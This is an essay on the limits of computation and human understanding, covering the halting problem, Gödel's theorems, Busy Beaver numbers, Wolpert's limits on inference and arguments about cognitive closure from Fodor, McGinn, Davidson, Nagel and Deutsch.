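Presburger's procedure can settle every question about adding whole numbers. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped that somebody would find a procedure that could do the same for all of mathematics, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that none exists. Turing's proof rests on the seemingly much simpler question of whether a computer program will ever stop.

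### Programs that never stop

A program that counts down from ten to zero soon halts, but one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number never does. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Running the program is not enough, because one that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow.

Suppose somebody wrote a program H that always finished and always gave the right answer.

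1. We could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input.
2. D first asks H whether P halts when P's input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have answered yes, so D loops for ever. If D never halts, H must have answered no, so D stops.

Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist. This is Cantor's diagonal method again, with programs in place of decimals.

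The proof allows H unlimited time and memory, so this is a limit in principle. A real computer has finite memory, so a bigger computer could in theory decide whether the smaller one halts by tracking its states until it stops or repeats one. But this could take far too long to be practical, since even a 300-bit memory has more possible states than the visible universe has atoms.

Church and Turing also believed that a program can carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step without insight. If they were right, no new kind of procedure will solve the halting problem. Quantum computers could do some calculations much faster, but they could not solve the halting problem either.

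### From halting to incompleteness

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a program to check any proof. A program can therefore find every proof in the system by checking all strings of symbols, shortest first. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. His first incompleteness theorem predates Turing's work, but it follows quickly from the halting problem if the system proves only true statements.

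1. Suppose the system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it never halts.
2. Then we could solve the halting problem by searching through the proofs until one of the two turned up.
3. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there is a program for which the system proves neither.

That program never halts, because if it did, a record of its steps would be a proof that it halts. So "this program never halts" is a true statement that the system cannot prove.

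defuse.ca's *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* gives an example of such a program, M, which searches the system's proofs for one that M never halts, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, M would find it and halt. The record of M's steps would then prove that M halts, so the system would contradict itself. Therefore, if the system is consistent, M never halts, but the system cannot prove that.

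That last piece of reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the system. So if the system could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that M never halts, which a consistent system cannot do. Therefore, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### The Busy Beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó looked for a very simple example of something that no program can compute. He used Turing machines, the idealised computers that Turing had described in 1936. Such a machine moves along an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step it reads one cell and follows a rule that depends on the digit and the machine's current "state", so a machine with two states, A and B, needs only four rules.

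| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

If this machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, it halts at the sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape. Every other two-state machine either halts by the sixth step or never halts.

Radó defined S(*n*) as the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. For example, S(2) = 6. No program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*, because we could use it to solve the halting problem for these machines. We could run any *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if it was still going, we would know that it would never stop.

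*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved that S(5), the most steps a five-state machine can take before halting, is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for that many steps in 1989, but nobody could show that no other five-state machine halts later. The rules for such a machine can be written in about 16.7 trillion ways. After leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches, the collaboration still had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

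They wrote programs called "deciders", each of which can settle whether the machines in a large family halt. A typical decider looks for a set of tape patterns that the machine can never leave once it is in one of them. If the set includes the starting pattern and no halting pattern, the machine never halts. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

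The proof was complete in spring 2024. It consists of more than 27,000 lines written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Coq itself works through all 181 million machines, which nobody has done by hand. The contributors understand the deciders and why they are reliable, but there may be no short explanation of why the answer is 47,176,870.

In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this value. Blanchard and colleagues now make the same prediction about S(6), partly in fun. They know a six-state machine that halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. There is also a six-state machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a puzzle about whole numbers. Start with 8. If a number is even, multiply it by 3/2. If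 it is odd, multiply it by 3, subtract 1 and halve the result. The sequence begins

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

Antihydra halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If the sequence were random, with odd and even numbers equally likely, the chance of this ever happening would be less than one in a number with 224 million digits. The sequence is not random, though, and mathematicians have not proved whether Antihydra halts. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has been unsolved since the 1930s.

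AI systems have begun to work on these machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini that simulates a machine, looks for rules that summarise many steps at once, and proves the rules in Lean, another proof checker. According to a Russian press report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found previously undocumented rules for 11 six-state machines. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts, so knowing exactly how a machine behaves from one stage to the next may not be enough to tell whether it will halt.

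### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Most mathematicians take Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with one further axiom, as the foundation of their subject. A Turing machine can list the proofs in ZF one by one and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove that it never halts. ZF also cannot prove that the machine halts, unless ZF proves something false.

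*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF set theory cannot settle. The machine had 7,910 states, and its design relied on a claim by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has published no proof of it. Others soon found much smaller machines. According to *Logical independence*, a page on the collaborative site BusyBeaverWiki, the record was 432 states in August 2025 and 215 on 21 October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used the language model Claude to write a formal proof about it. According to the page, its history relies partly on the discoverers' own reports, but BusyBeaverWiki also lists a computer-checked proof of the 215-state record in ordinary arithmetic.

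So ZF cannot determine S(215), or S(*n*) for any larger *n*. The five-state proof uses nothing beyond ZF, so the first value ZF cannot determine lies somewhere from S(6) to S(215). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who lists this among his favourite open problems in his survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, has guessed that ZF already cannot determine S(20).

Almost all mathematicians still believe that the 215-state machine never halts, because they believe that ZF is consistent. A system with stronger axioms can prove that the machine never halts, but the proof is only as trustworthy as those axioms, and anyone who doubts ZF would normally doubt them too.

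### Outguessing a predictor

Prediction has a similar limit. A program can read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before it appears. A very simple one might guess whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

This predictor gets every term of the sequence 101010… wrong, although a child could continue it. A better program would detect the alternation, but it would get every term of some other sequence wrong. Running the program, writing down the opposite of its prediction, and repeating these steps produces that sequence.

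The computer scientist Shane Legg works out what this implies in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not help, because the sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor gives a lower probability. A sequence of words could defeat a language model in the same way.

Legg measures the complexity K of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A program for the opposite sequence needs only the predictor *p* and a few extra instructions, so

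K(opposite sequence) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*,

where *c* is a fixed number of bits for those instructions. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, which means that on each of them it eventually stops making mistakes. It never learns its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*. It follows that

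K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

Such predictors exist. One of Legg's examples runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts by following one whose output agrees with the digits so far. To avoid waiting for programs that have got stuck, it has to start with a count of the programs that will go on producing digits for ever. That count exists, but no general method can find it, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem.

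Legg also shows that beyond some level of complexity, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. If it could, a short program could search for the proof and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor this powerful has no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

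These results are about learning *every* sequence up to a certain complexity, and nature may not produce the difficult ones. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that demand a complex predictor therefore take an enormous amount of computation to generate. This helps only in principle, because the short predictor is far too slow to use. At the hundredth digit, it would have to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each.

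### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one moment. He thought nothing would be uncertain to it and it would see the future as clearly as the past. The usual objection comes from quantum mechanics, but Laplace could reply that physics might one day return to deterministic laws.

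Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives an objection to Laplace's demon that does not depend on what the laws of physics are. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account of his work, *Can scientists know that they do not know?* (2014), he was dissatisfied with earlier attempts to apply Turing's theorem to the universe because they assume that the laws of physics have the structure of Turing's machines. Wolpert assumes only that the demon is part of the universe it is trying to know.

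Wolpert treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device". A device has a set-up, which fixes the question it is working on, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. Both are facts about the universe. A device can infer something, in his sense, if for every yes-or-no question about that thing there is a set-up that guarantees the right conclusion.

Someone could ask the demon, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. So there is always at least one thing a device cannot infer, namely its own conclusion. Staying silent would not help, because the question could be about what the demon privately concludes. If it concludes nothing, it has not inferred the answer.

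Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), considers whether Laplace could build a second demon to infer what the first one cannot. Nothing rules this out, but two demons cannot each infer the other's conclusions if they can be set up independently. Suppose the first is asked, "Will the second demon answer yes?" and the second is asked, "Will the first demon answer no?" The first is right only if the two answers are the same, and the second only if they are different, so they cannot both be right.

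Wolpert says his results show Laplace to be wrong "in a limited sense". They would not affect a demon outside the universe, such as the God of many theologians. A demon inside it might still predict every eclipse for the next million years. The theorem guarantees only that this demon would fail when asked to predict its own answer, which does not seem to be a deep fact about nature.

The failure can also involve ordinary objects, though. If a lamp is wired to light up when the demon answers no, and the demon is asked whether the lamp will light up, it must get the answer wrong, even though a lamp is easy to understand. A bystander who sees the wiring and knows how the demon works could get it right. Similarly, a forecaster who can predict what people will do if they never hear the forecast may be unable to publish a forecast that comes true.

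### Gödel's either-or

Whether these limits apply to people depends partly on whether the mind works like a computer. Gödel discussed this in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951. He considered all the mathematics that people could ever prove, by any correct reasoning and with unlimited time. Either some machine could produce exactly these results, or none could.

If no machine could prove all the mathematics that people can prove, then the human mind, in Gödel's words, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine". If some machine could, its results would form a consistent formal system. The statement that this system is consistent would be true, but no human being could ever prove it, because everything people can prove is already in the system, and the system cannot prove its own consistency. Some mathematical problems would then be unsolvable for us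 by any means. Gödel expressed them as problems about whole-number solutions to equations, a familiar subject in mathematics.

Gödel claimed only that at least one of these alternatives must be true, and both could be. He leaned towards the first because he doubted that people would ask questions that human reason could never answer.

The argument is hard to fault if there is a definite collection of everything that people could ever prove. But people die and real mathematicians make mistakes, so this collection belongs to an idealised mind, and it is unclear which human features that mind is supposed to keep. The philosopher Peter Koellner has studied formal theories of truth and provability in which Gödel's either-or statement is provable, but neither half can be proved or refuted by itself.

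### Lucas and Penrose

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could establish the first half. In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), he imagined being shown a machine that is supposed to model his mind. Gödel's method yields a statement that the machine cannot prove but that Lucas can see is true, so he is not that machine. Since he can repeat this with any machine, he concluded that he is not a machine.

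The physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding involves something no computer can simulate, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that a future theory of gravity and quantum mechanics will describe.

The standard objection, which Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the Gödel statement is true only if the machine is consistent. What Lucas can prove is

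*if the machine is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true*,

and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, Lucas must also establish that it is consistent. That may be easy for a small system of arithmetic. But a machine that modelled everything Lucas could ever prove would be vastly complicated, and he could not just look at it and see that it never leads to a contradiction. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought that his own few axioms were obviously true until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. And if Lucas *is* a consistent machine, Gödel's second theorem implies that he cannot prove his own consistency. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

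Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that he was concerned with what they can establish beyond doubt in principle. He also gave a second argument, which doesn't need anyone to inspect a machine. Suppose I know that I am a certain machine F, and that my reasoning is sound. Then I can also trust the larger system consisting of F and the statement "I am F". So I can see that this system's Gödel statement is true, although the system cannot prove it. But if I am F, the larger system should be able to prove everything I can see to be true. Penrose concluded that I am not F.

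The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the problem in Penrose's argument comes from assuming that a thinker knows its own reasoning is sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the thinker is a machine. If he is right, Penrose has shown that nobody can know their own reasoning is sound in this way, which leaves open whether people are machines.

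C. H. Whiteley had made a shorter argument in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but if Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. This doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than other people. Likewise, a machine isn't less intelligent than Lucas just because others can prove a statement about it that it can't prove itself.

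Penrose could still be right about the brain, but he would need evidence from physics or biology. Gödel's theorems do not supply it.

### Stronger systems and oracles

A system that cannot prove its own consistency can always have a stronger successor, which adds the missing statement as a new axiom. The successor cannot prove *its* own consistency, so we can repeat the step:

T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent", T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent", …

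Combining all these systems into one produces another formal system with the same gap, and the process starts again. Besides the 215-state machine, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose behaviour remains unsettled even after we add both the further axiom and a strong assumption about very large infinite sets to ZF, again if the resulting system is consistent.

Turing studied such sequences of systems in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He found that every true statement of the form "this program never halts" can be proved at the stage just after the first infinite one, if one describes the stages in the right way. But the right description in effect contains the answer, so choosing it is as hard as answering the original question.

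In the same thesis Turing introduced the oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind, without any account of how it does so. A computer connected to a halting oracle could tell whether any ordinary program halts, and could work out S(*n*) for every *n*. But the proof about H and D also applies to programs that can consult the oracle, so the computer could not tell which of those programs halt. A second oracle could, but programs that consult it would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

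Wolpert suspects that human mathematics is deeply limited because people ultimately have to formulate it in human language, and he asks whether tools that extend the mind could ever remove such limits. Work on ever stronger formal systems and oracles makes this worry precise. Whatever axioms, computing power or oracle a mind adds to itself, there are still questions that it cannot answer and a stronger mind could.

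This is a strong argument against a final, complete intelligence, but it has the same gap as the argument about languages and facts. For every oracle there is a question it cannot answer, but it doesn't follow that there is a question no oracle could answer. There is none, since Turing's definition allows an oracle for any question. Nobody has any idea how to build one, however. As far as physicists know, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could simulate every physical process, so people and their machines may be unable to answer any question that such a computer couldn't.

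### No method for every case

People can compute particular values of S, such as S(5), even though S is uncomputable. As Aaronson explains in a comment on *Busy Beaver Updates*, "uncomputable" means only that no single program gives the right answer for every *n*.

The same is true of halting. For any one program, a very short program correctly reports whether it halts, because either "print yes" or "print no" must be right. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out people finding out which, and they often can. Excluding duplicates, there are about 33 billion six-state machines for which to settle whether they halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that on 30 October 2026 only 1,303 remained, or about one in 25 million, and that AI systems had helped with many of the last thousand or so to be settled. This proportion somewhat overstates the progress, since most small machines behave simply and the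 few that remain are the hardest. But no theorem shows that any of these 1,303 is beyond human or artificial mathematicians.

Some other limits on computing are only conjectures. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago, holds roughly that for certain problems no program can do much better than trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it, according to an AFP interview in The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Impagliazzo, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams were helping to organise an independent review. If the claims hold up, a limit that many experts believed in does not exist. The halting theorem, by contrast, has a proof that students have checked for 90 years, and it could be overturned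 only if that proof contained a mistake.

Aaronson's comment also describes a procedure that would reach any Busy Beaver number. Someone would run all the *n*-state machines at once and write down the number of steps whenever one halted. Because there are finitely many machines, the last one that will ever halt would eventually do so, and the last number written down would be S(*n*). But the other machines would still be running and might show no sign that they would never stop, so the person would have the right answer without knowing it.

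## Could there be concepts that human minds cannot form?

Mathematicians can ask whether Antihydra halts, even if nobody ever finds out. There may also be questions people could never ask, because human minds cannot form the concepts involved. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a subject if the way it is built prevents it from forming the concepts or theories the subject requires.

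### Dogs and metallurgy

A dog can tell a steel bowl from a plastic one, but it will never understand metallurgy, no matter how many bowls it sees. Wolpert gives the more extreme example of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism that cannot grasp what a question is, let alone answer one about the physical world. He asks whether understanding reality requires something else, as basic as questions and answers, that humans can never imagine.

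The example of the dog proves that a subject can exist even if some minds cannot grasp it. It also suggests that a mind can have such a limit without noticing, since dogs presumably don't notice that they can't understand metallurgy. That people notice no such limit in their own minds is therefore poor evidence that there is none. But the example doesn't show that people have one unless they are like dogs in the relevant way.

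Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, recalls that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in a public debate to the idea that there are concepts human minds cannot form. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask each other questions, think about them and improve them.

This is a good reply to anyone who names a question and says that people could never answer it. It has less force against Wolpert, who wonders about things people could not even put as a question. Boudry accepts that nobody can rule out unknown unknowns of this kind, but he thinks nothing can be said about them and that it is arrogant to assume they will always be unknown.

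### Minds with a structure of their own

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He based this on what any scientific theory of the mind would have to look like. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks the argument into steps, which are roughly these:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure. Things without one, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything.
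2. A mind's built-in structure limits the thoughts it can have.
3. A mind with such limits is closed to some truths about the world.
4. So the human mind is closed to some truths about the world.

The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from his work on language. He argued that children learn to speak so quickly because their brains are built for certain kinds of grammar, which would make other grammars hard or impossible to learn in the same way. He suggested that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which gives them access to some theories and not to others. He called the questions within its reach problems and those beyond it mysteries. Heredity was a problem, since biologists eventually explained it. For a rat, a maze that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction is a mystery, because the rat will never master it, though it can learn many other mazes. Chomsky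 thought some questions were probably mysteries for humans too, though he did not claim to know exactly which.

Vlerick accepts that human thinking has biological limits but rejects step 3. He distinguishes between a representation and the thing it represents. A bat finds a moth by echo and a person finds it by sight. The person cannot perceive the moth as the bat does, but both have found the same moth. Similarly, alien scientists might have theories that no human could follow, but those theories might be about things that people can describe in their own way.

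This shows that limits on thinking don't by themselves imply closure. But the dog's limits do keep it from understanding metallurgy, so such limits sometimes have the effect that Fodor and Chomsky describe. Vlerick doesn't deny that the same could be true of people, but he argues that the mind being a biological organ isn't enough to prove it.

### McGinn on mind and brain

In "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn argued that humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains it. People find only experiences when they look inward, and only cells, chemicals and electrical signals when they examine a brain. They could also infer things they cannot observe, as physicists inferred atoms. But McGinn thought that whatever people infer to explain what they see in a brain will be the same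 kind of thing, since nothing they see there requires consciousness to explain it. He concluded that P is out of human reach, although it may be quite ordinary and another kind of mind might easily understand it.

The step about inference is doubtful. Physicists have arrived at concepts very unlike anything they observe, such as curved space-time. Scientists studying consciousness must also explain more than what a brain looks like, because people can report their experiences while a machine records their brain activity. McGinn could answer that matching reports with recordings only shows that the two go together and doesn't explain why.

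In 1993 he added a more general account of human thinking, suggesting that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the rules by which these combine, as a linguist analyses sentences into words. Consciousness, the self and free will seem to resist this treatment. Vlerick replies that statistical sciences such as epidemiology don't seem to work this way either. Epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer long before anyone could trace the process from molecule to tumour.

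Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn's evidence does not show that people could never find the true theory of consciousness. He describes how the head spins when people try to make sense of consciousness, but that may show only that they could never grasp the theory intuitively. Quantum mechanics may already be a theory that people have found but cannot grasp intuitively. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

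If this is right, people might one day know the true theory of consciousness without comprehending it. That would still be a serious limit, though different from McGinn's. Bewilderment can also fade. Boudry quotes the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that it once seemed just as absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill people.

### The cost of a clever brain

Wolpert starts from the fact that a brain uses more energy, gram for gram, than almost any other organ. Complicated abilities such as sight and resistance to disease are common in nature, but high abstract intelligence is extremely rare, which suggests to him that its disadvantages to an animal usually outweigh its benefits. Natural selection should therefore have left people with little more intelligence than their ancestors needed on the African savannah. If a complete science requires some ability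 that did not help those ancestors survive and was not a by-product of one that did, people would lack that ability and could never complete their science.

Wolpert supposes that a complete science requires such an ability, but he gives no independent evidence for this. The same reasoning might have led someone to predict that no savannah ape would ever discover quantum mechanics. Wolpert sees this difficulty, and suggests that people got so far because their tools and culture improved each other. He suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities people already had, without adding any wholly new kind, but he hopes that future AI systems might go further.

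He also offers a statistical argument. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one of them except ours certainly lacks the abilities needed to understand reality in full, because none could understand even human science. Wolpert applies a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance of a success from earlier trials. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After N failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

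∫*p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ᴺ d*p* = 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) ÷ 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After eight failures, the probability is one in ten. After a billion, it is about one in a billion, so it seems almost certain that human beings fall short too.

But no other species can prove that there is no largest prime number either, so the same calculation gives people a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to prove it, even though Euclid did so more than 2,000 years ago.

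The rule works only if the trials are alike, as tosses of the same coin are. Most species have had nothing resembling language, and related species share their limits, so a thousand kinds of beetle are not a thousand separate trials. Humans are also not a random draw from the list, because only a very unusual species could ask the question. If we count only other species known to have developed science, N is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is its starting value before any evidence.

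Even 1/2 seems generous, because a species that lacks a single concept fails to meet the "in full" standard. So Wolpert may well be right that people fall short, but the billions of other species add little evidence for that conclusion.

### Tools, metaphors and other people

Boudry imagines alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They would have found an ape that had no writing, mathematics or scientific instruments, could not see bacteria, and had no idea that space might be curved. They might well have reported that most of the cosmos was beyond its understanding. But human brains have hardly changed since then, and people now know about bacteria and curved space.

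People use aids to understand things they could not grasp with their minds alone. Instruments turn ultraviolet light into something the eye can see, paper extends memory, and computer models simulate a climate that nobody could picture as a whole. Metaphors also help. Eighteenth-century researchers reasoned about electric currents by thinking of electricity as a fluid, and their successors dropped the parts of the comparison that did not fit. Most important, scientists can divide a problem among themselves and build on the work of people who died long ago. Vlerick argues that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn confuse what an unaided mind can do with what a mind can do with these aids. Boudry thinks that anyone who declares a problem permanently insoluble should have to show why no combination of them would ever help.

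That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims that people will never solve a particular problem. But the story of the anthropologists gives only limited reassurance. We can tell that they were wrong about bacteria and curved space because people have since discovered both. If their report had also listed things that people can never conceive, we could not check that part.

People working together can also produce knowledge that nobody fully understands, such as the computer-checked proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value. Boudry himself suggests that science may gradually slow down, with each advance taking more effort than the last, without ever reaching a fixed limit. People living through such a slowdown might find it very hard to tell a problem that needs another thousand years from one that humans will never solve.

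### Finite strings of symbols

Wolpert sees the form of mathematics as another sign of human limits. Every proof is a finite list of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols. Human language has the same form, and it developed for purposes such as talking around a campfire. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this form were also suited to describing all of reality. He compares people to ants that could express the laws of nature only as scent trails and congratulated themselves on having exactly the ability they needed.

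Wolpert tries to imagine other kinds of mathematics, such as one in which the steps of a proof form a continuous line instead of following one another like the words in a sentence. Logicians do study systems with infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert notes that they define and reason about these systems in ordinary papers of finite length. He thinks people can only point towards such mathematics, not think in it.

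The comparison with ants probably understates what strings of symbols can do. A string of digits can record a photograph, a symphony or a map of scent trails as precisely as anyone likes. A finite string can also define an infinite object, as the one-line definition of a circle does. The finite form of mathematics therefore does not prove that mathematics leaves anything out. Wolpert could answer that people have tested mathematics only on things they can perceive or imagine.

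Wolpert's own essay is a finite string of symbols. If such strings cannot capture all of reality, the essay may leave out something that would refute it. Wolpert accepts this, but replies that mathematicians trust their theorems even though they cannot prove that their axioms are consistent. He adds that the mere possibility of a refutation is no reason to reject an argument. That seems right, but someone who thinks human mathematics is adequate can defend her view the same way.

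### Could a language be true but untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that it even makes sense to speak of concepts that are permanently beyond us. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he treated a set of concepts as a language, so that minds with radically different concepts would have languages that nobody could translate into each other. Suppose that aliens make noises which nobody can translate, but which are supposed to be a largely true description of the world. Davidson asked what it means to call such noises true. The best account he knew was Tarski's, which pairs each sentence with the condition under which it is true:

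"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German. If nobody can translate the aliens' noises, nobody can complete a line like this for any of those noises. Davidson concluded that people don't really understand what it would mean for a language to be true but untranslatable.

Davidson also considered languages that people could translate only in part. To work out what a stranger's words mean, we have to assume that she is right about most of what she sees. If she points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back, she may have misjudged the position of the mast, or she may use the word differently. Davidson argued that there is no sharp line between having different beliefs and having different concepts, so partial failures of translation do not clearly reveal alien concepts either.

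Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can speak and ask questions, but they can never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagines a world where everybody is like this, and one of them, whom he calls Realist junior, suggests that there may be truths none of them could ever understand. A follower of Davidson answers that this makes no sense, because nobody could express such truths in their language. Realist junior would be right, since magnets would still obey Maxwell's equations. Nagel sees no reason why Davidson's argument should be any better when people with ordinary adult minds use it.

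This seems a strong reply. Nagel's people can make sense of the idea of a truth beyond them without an example of one. They also fit the argument for closure better than dogs do, because they can ask questions.

Nagel's example is people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot understand Maxwell's equations. It is less clear that they lack the concepts. Perhaps a patient teacher could explain electric fields to them in words they know, if they could only remember the beginning of the explanation when they reached the end. In that case, their limit would be a practical one. The example shows that truths beyond human concepts are possible, but not that there are any.

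### Running any program

David Deutsch takes the most optimistic view, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain whatever can be explained. The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* describes his idea of a good explanation as one whose details are hard to change without spoiling it. Someone who explains winter by the moods of the gods can swap one god for another and still predict four seasons. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation, because without it there would be no seasons. Deutsch thinks every good explanation raises the question of why its details are as they are, so inquiry would never end. On his view, it would also never meet a barrier.

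His argument against such a barrier comes from the theory of computation. Turing showed that a single machine can run any program, and a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do the same by following the instructions. If an alien's thinking is a kind of computation, a person could in principle carry out every step of it. The alien's only advantages would then be speed and memory, which people can build machines to supply.

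But a person can carry out the steps of a thought without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him how to answer Chinese questions by matching symbols. His answers are perfect, but he has no idea what they mean. Many of Searle's critics reply that the man, the rulebook and his notes together form a system that understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't help Deutsch. A person who worked through an alien's program by hand might be part of a system that understood the alien's theory, but she would not understand it herself.

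The ability to run any program is also common, and it doesn't by itself show that a system can understand anything. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed in 2019 that players can set up the card game *Magic: The Gathering* so that its rules force them to carry out any computation.

Deutsch could say that people would learn from the alien's program, rather than simply follow it, until its way of thinking became their own. People do learn new ways of thinking, and they seem to do so far more than any other animal. But Turing's theorem doesn't establish whether a human brain can reorganise itself to think *any* thought, because that is a question about brains.

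Lifespan is a more obvious obstacle. If an alien's brain performed 10¹⁵ simple steps a second, a person carrying out one step a second would need more than 30 million years to reproduce one second of its thinking. A computer could do it far faster, but then the person would only be reading the results.

Memory is a harder case. Wolpert mentions that people can hold only about seven separate items in mind at once. When the items form patterns, people get around this by grouping them, as a chess player sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single unit. But suppose an explanation had a thousand parts that all affected each other, and no grouping made it simpler. A person could write it down and check it line by line but might never see why it was true as a whole. More working memory would remove this limit, so it counts as a limit in practice. Yet a mind that could consider a thousand things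 at once would be so different from ours that it is hard to say whether it would still be human.

### Facts with the wrong shape

Hofweber gives four arguments that some facts are inconceivable to humans. One starts from evolution, another from a comparison between humans and honeybees, and a third from the claim that there are more facts than sentences. The fourth is that what people can represent and what is the case are two different things, so an exact match between them would be surprising and would need an explanation.

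He is most concerned about facts that require a *form* of thought that people lack. Many human thoughts attribute a property to an object, as in "the bridge is old", but "the bridge fell because the bolts rusted" joins two complete thoughts with "because". A creature that could only attribute properties to objects could not think the second thought. Human minds may lack other forms of thought in the same way.

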